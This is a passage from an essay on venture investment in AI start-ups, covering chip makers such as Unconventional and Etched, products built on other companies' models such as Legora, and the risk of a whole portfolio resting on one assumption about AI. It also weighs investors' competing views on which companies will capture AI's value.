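The test gave some evidence that a network of oscillators can do useful AI work. It could not show whether a real chip would work as well, how much energy it would save, or whether anyone could manufacture it cheaply. Like TerraPower's reactor simulations, it was a first test that needed no hardware. But Unconventional's investors had accepted a $4.5 billion valuation before they saw the result.

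Naveen Rao, the chief executive, invested $10 million of his own money on the same terms, according to The Next Web. He also plans to run the chips himself and sell their computing power to customers. That could be more profitable than selling chips, but it would probably require much more money and dilute the early investors further. EconoTimes' October 2026 account of the company's funding, *Etched, Unconventional AI and Legora Disclose $2.075 Billion in Funding*, lists no round after the seed.

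Etched, which makes chips for running trained models, shows how much a working product can raise a startup's valuation. It announced a funding round at a $10.3 billion valuation on 23 July 2026 and another at $21 billion on 18 August. Between the two, investors could learn how its first delivery, to the trading firm Jane Street, was working. Jane Street said it had tested the chip and liked the early results, then led the second round. It knew more about the product than most investors could, though a customer has an interest in keeping its supplier in business.

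Investors who joined in July almost doubled their money on paper in under four weeks. The company already had a chip and more than $1 billion in customer contracts when they invested, so this was not an early-stage bet.

Other chip companies are still some way from that point. SiMa.ai, which makes low-power chips for robots, drones and cars, raised $150 million for hardware due in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *SiMa.ai raises $150m at $1.45bn valuation to rival Nvidia at the edge*). Velaura AI raised $110 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion. It says its technology cuts power use by a factor of two to four, and it is talking to three of the four largest cloud companies (Dina, 2026, *Velaura AI raises $110mn for low-power AI chips*).

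A working chip is harder to copy than software, but rivals can make it unnecessary. If ordinary chips doubled their efficiency every two years, a new design that used a quarter of today's power would lose its advantage in four years. The solar start-ups that lost to cheaper silicon panels had the same problem.

### Products built on other companies' models

A start-up that builds on another company's AI model can run its first test for very little money. It pays that company for each use, puts its own software on top, and finds out within months whether customers want the product.

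Legora, which makes software for lawyers, passed $100 million in annualised revenue in April 2026, less than 18 months after its general launch. By October more than 2,100 law firms and legal departments were using it, up from more than 1,000 customers in April. This growth is strong evidence of demand, but Legora's latest valuation already reflects it, at $5.6 billion, or about 56 times its annualised revenue in April.

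The main danger for a startup that builds on another company's model is that the model company replaces the startup's product. A better model may do the same job without extra software, or the model company may launch a rival product. It may also raise its prices.

Suppose a start-up charges $100 a month and pays $40 of that to the company whose model it uses. The model company spends $15 on computing and keeps $25. If it sells its own version of the product for $60, it keeps $45 from each customer who switches. If the start-up matched the $60 price, it would have $20 left after paying for the model, down from $60, to cover its staff and sales costs.

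AI coding tools are the clearest case so far of a model company winning a market for products built on its models. Anthropic supplies models to companies that make such tools, but its own Claude Code had already won more than half the market among large companies. That share doesn't measure how much business start-ups lost, because the market was growing quickly and some of Claude Code's customers may never have used another tool.

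Stock-market investors seem to have similar worries about older software companies. *After Certainty* (dcahn, 2026), an essay by the venture investor David Cahn, describes a consensus in 2026 for buying shares in chip makers and selling shares in software companies. A company's share price can fall because investors expect it to lose customers, even if it never does.

Robotics companies could be next. Steve Jang of Kindred Ventures predicted in December 2025 that many robotics start-ups would suffer when better models arrived, because they had built their products around primitive ones. Gao, on the same panel, thought companies that just add AI to an existing task were vulnerable. She prefers products that become part of how a large customer works, because the customer would have to change much more than the model to replace them. PitchBook gave the same reason for expecting Claude Code's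 customers to stay, so model companies can have this advantage too.

### More experiments for the same money

Better models also help start-ups. Using a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper, and AI can write much of the software for a new product.

Suppose a team once needed $400,000 to build a product and test it with customers, and can now do it for $100,000. An investor with $4 million can then pay for 40 tests instead of ten. If each idea has a 2% chance of becoming a big success, the chance of finding at least one rises from 18% to 55%. The cloud-computing study found a similar change after 2005, when cheaper tests led investors to fund more long shots.

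But a product that one team can build in three months is also easy for another team to copy. Cheap tests help an investor most when the start-up learns or builds something that rivals can't quickly reproduce, such as a large private dataset or the trust of cautious customers.

Some companies are trying to make hardware tests cheaper too. Architect Labs is building an AI that designs and checks custom chips, and Kindred Ventures led its seed round (Dina, 2026, *Architect Labs raises $24M for AI custom chip design*). Oxmiq Labs raised $35 million to license out a chip design that other companies can build on (Dina, 2026, *Raja Koduri's Oxmiq raises $35m to rent out AI chip design*). If either succeeds, a start-up may be able to try a new chip without first raising hundreds of millions of dollars.

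### When many companies depend on one assumption

A fund that backs 20 AI companies may be much less diversified than it looks. New laboratories need the market to have room for another good model. Chip makers need customers to keep buying more computing power. Companies that build products on others' models usually need those models to improve, but not so much that customers no longer need the product.

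Suppose each company has a 10% chance of a huge success. If the companies succeed or fail independently, a fund with 20 of them has a 12% chance of having no huge success. Now suppose they all depend on one assumption about AI that has a 50% chance of being right. Each company has a 20% chance of a huge success if the assumption is right and no chance if it is wrong. Each company's overall chance is still 10%, but the fund now has a 51% chance of having no huge success.

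| Companies in the fund | Independent | All need the assumption to be right | Half need it right, half need it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 55% | 33% |
| 20 | 12% | 51% | 11% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 50% | under 0.01% |

Each figure is the chance that a fund has no huge success. Backing more companies hardly helps in the middle column, because they all fail if the assumption is wrong. Including companies that would benefit if it were wrong helps far more. For example, a fund that owns chip makers could also back a lab like Flapping Airplanes, which might do best if computing power became scarce or expensive. The two bets don't offset each other perfectly, because cheaper training could also lead people to train more models and buy more chips.

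AI companies also depend on the same sources of money. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Wanted $30BN. It Got $11BN* (2026), weak results at Google, Amazon and Intel made large investors more cautious about OpenAI's latest round, so OpenAI turned to wealthy families and individuals. The rating agency S&P had lowered its outlook for Meta to negative because of Meta's spending on AI, according to the same briefing.

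If companies like these cut their spending, chip start-ups would lose customers and new laboratories would lose investors at the same time. This makes financing risk worse than for a mixed group of start-ups. A laboratory could make good progress and still run out of money because of disappointing results at an unrelated company.

### Who will keep the value

AI could create enormous value and still be a poor investment if competition passes most of that value on to customers. Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor, predicted roughly this in a 2025 essay for Colossus, an investing publication. Like Perez, he sees AI as a late product of the computing revolution.

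Neumann compares AI with container shipping. Malcom McLean launched the first container ship in 1956, and most people doubted it would work. By about 1965 its advantages were obvious, and every large shipping line entered the business. They built too many ships and cut their prices, and profits collapsed. Neumann can find only two people who became rich from container shipping itself. McLean sold his company in 1969, and the shipping magnate Daniel Ludwig sold shares that year for about six times what he had paid in 1965. Retailers such as IKEA and Walmart, which used cheap shipping to sell more goods at low prices, gained far more.

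Large computer makers ignored personal computers in the 1970s because their customers weren't asking for them, which gave start-ups years to grow. Cheap parts also let hobbyists experiment without permission. Intel's 8080 chip had an initial list price of $360, but a rival sold a chip for $25, cheap enough for Steve Wozniak to build the first Apple prototype. Neumann argues that AI, by contrast, took nobody by surprise, and large companies started competing almost at once.

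He expects a few large technology companies to end up funding and owning the surviving model companies. He expects companies that build products on those models to lose money as a group. Chip makers may do well for a while, but their share prices already reflect high expectations, and a small drop in demand could hurt them badly, as it hurt shipbuilders after 1973. Most of the benefit would go to consumers, and some to businesses that use AI to offer services such as health care or education more cheaply.

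This would be bad for venture funds even if some of those businesses were new, because companies that only use AI may not need much money from investors. IKEA never raised venture capital, and Costco raised one round in 1983 before listing two years later. Neumann also estimates that the gains would be modest for most existing companies. If AI added 7% to the economy over ten years and all of it went to industries that make up a third of the economy, those industries would grow only about 2% more a year.

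Neumann's advice not to start investing in model companies looks wrong so far. By the time Anthropic listed, the stakes its investors bought in September 2025 were worth 5.9 times what they had paid. Ludwig made about the same multiple, but he had sold his shares, while most of the venture funds still hold theirs. Neumann would look right if model companies' profit margins fell as rivals caught up, and if businesses that use AI gained more than those that sell it.

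Neumann also writes in his Colossus essay that he would change his mind if anyone could train and use a model on a laptop. Open-weight models are a step in that direction because users don't need a large company's permission to experiment with them. But Inkling has 975 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even at half a byte each, they would need almost 500 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Training such a model also takes much more computing power than running it.

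Other investors think start-ups will have plenty of time to profit. Founder Collective's *If AGI Is Coming, Why Invest in Anything?* answers a question from Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. He asked why anyone would back a start-up for five to ten years if AI might soon match people at almost everything. The venture firm replies that venture capital "funds adoption", not inventions, and that adoption is slow. Smartphones took ten years to reach 70% of Americans. Laws, habits and energy supplies could slow AI's adoption too, leaving new companies years of work.

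One of Founder Collective's own examples, the self-driving car company Cruise, complicates this. Founder Collective invested in Cruise in 2014, and General Motors bought the company two years later. Nearly a decade after the purchase, cars that could drive themselves anywhere still didn't exist. Founder Collective was paid long before people could adopt the technology, because General Motors expected that they would. When adoption is slow, investors whose companies don't find such a buyer also have to wait longer.

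The best evidence for Founder Collective's view would be customers who kept paying the same start-ups through several generations of better models. Legora has grown rapidly, but it is too young to show whether customers will stay that long. Neumann's view would look stronger if customers left as soon as a general model could do the job.

In *Four Futures*, the venture firm Union Square Ventures says the answer depends on how quickly models will improve, and whether a few private models will stay far ahead or many will be about equally good.

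| | A few private models far ahead | Many models about equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Leading model companies and their suppliers of energy and hardware | Models that lead in particular fields, and tools that let AI systems deal with one another |
| Slow progress | Specialised models trained on unusual data | Products that become more useful as more people use them |

Investors can check both conditions by tracking how long open-weight models take to match the best private ones, and whether each new generation can do tasks that start-ups now charge for. A long lead for private models and fast progress would favour the largest model companies. Start-ups that build products on top of the models would benefit from a short lead and slow progress. But USV sees opportunities for start-ups in all four cases, so the scheme helps more with choosing between AI companies than with deciding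 whether they are good investments at current prices.

Cahn is less willing to predict who will win. In *After Certainty* he argues that nobody knows what AI will be able to do next, which business models will last, or how much value each kind of company will keep. He sees this uncertainty as an opportunity, since companies such as Uber and Airbnb came out of the similarly uncertain early years of smartphones and cloud computing. He also says many of today's hardware companies need hundreds of millions of dollars to compete, which makes small early bets on them difficult.

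Uncertainty helps an investor only if it keeps the price low enough. Cahn's view would gain support if, after counting all the failures, investors in hard-to-judge AI companies earned more than investors in the obvious leaders. Unconventional's seed investors accepted a lot of uncertainty but got no clear discount for it at a $4.5 billion valuation.
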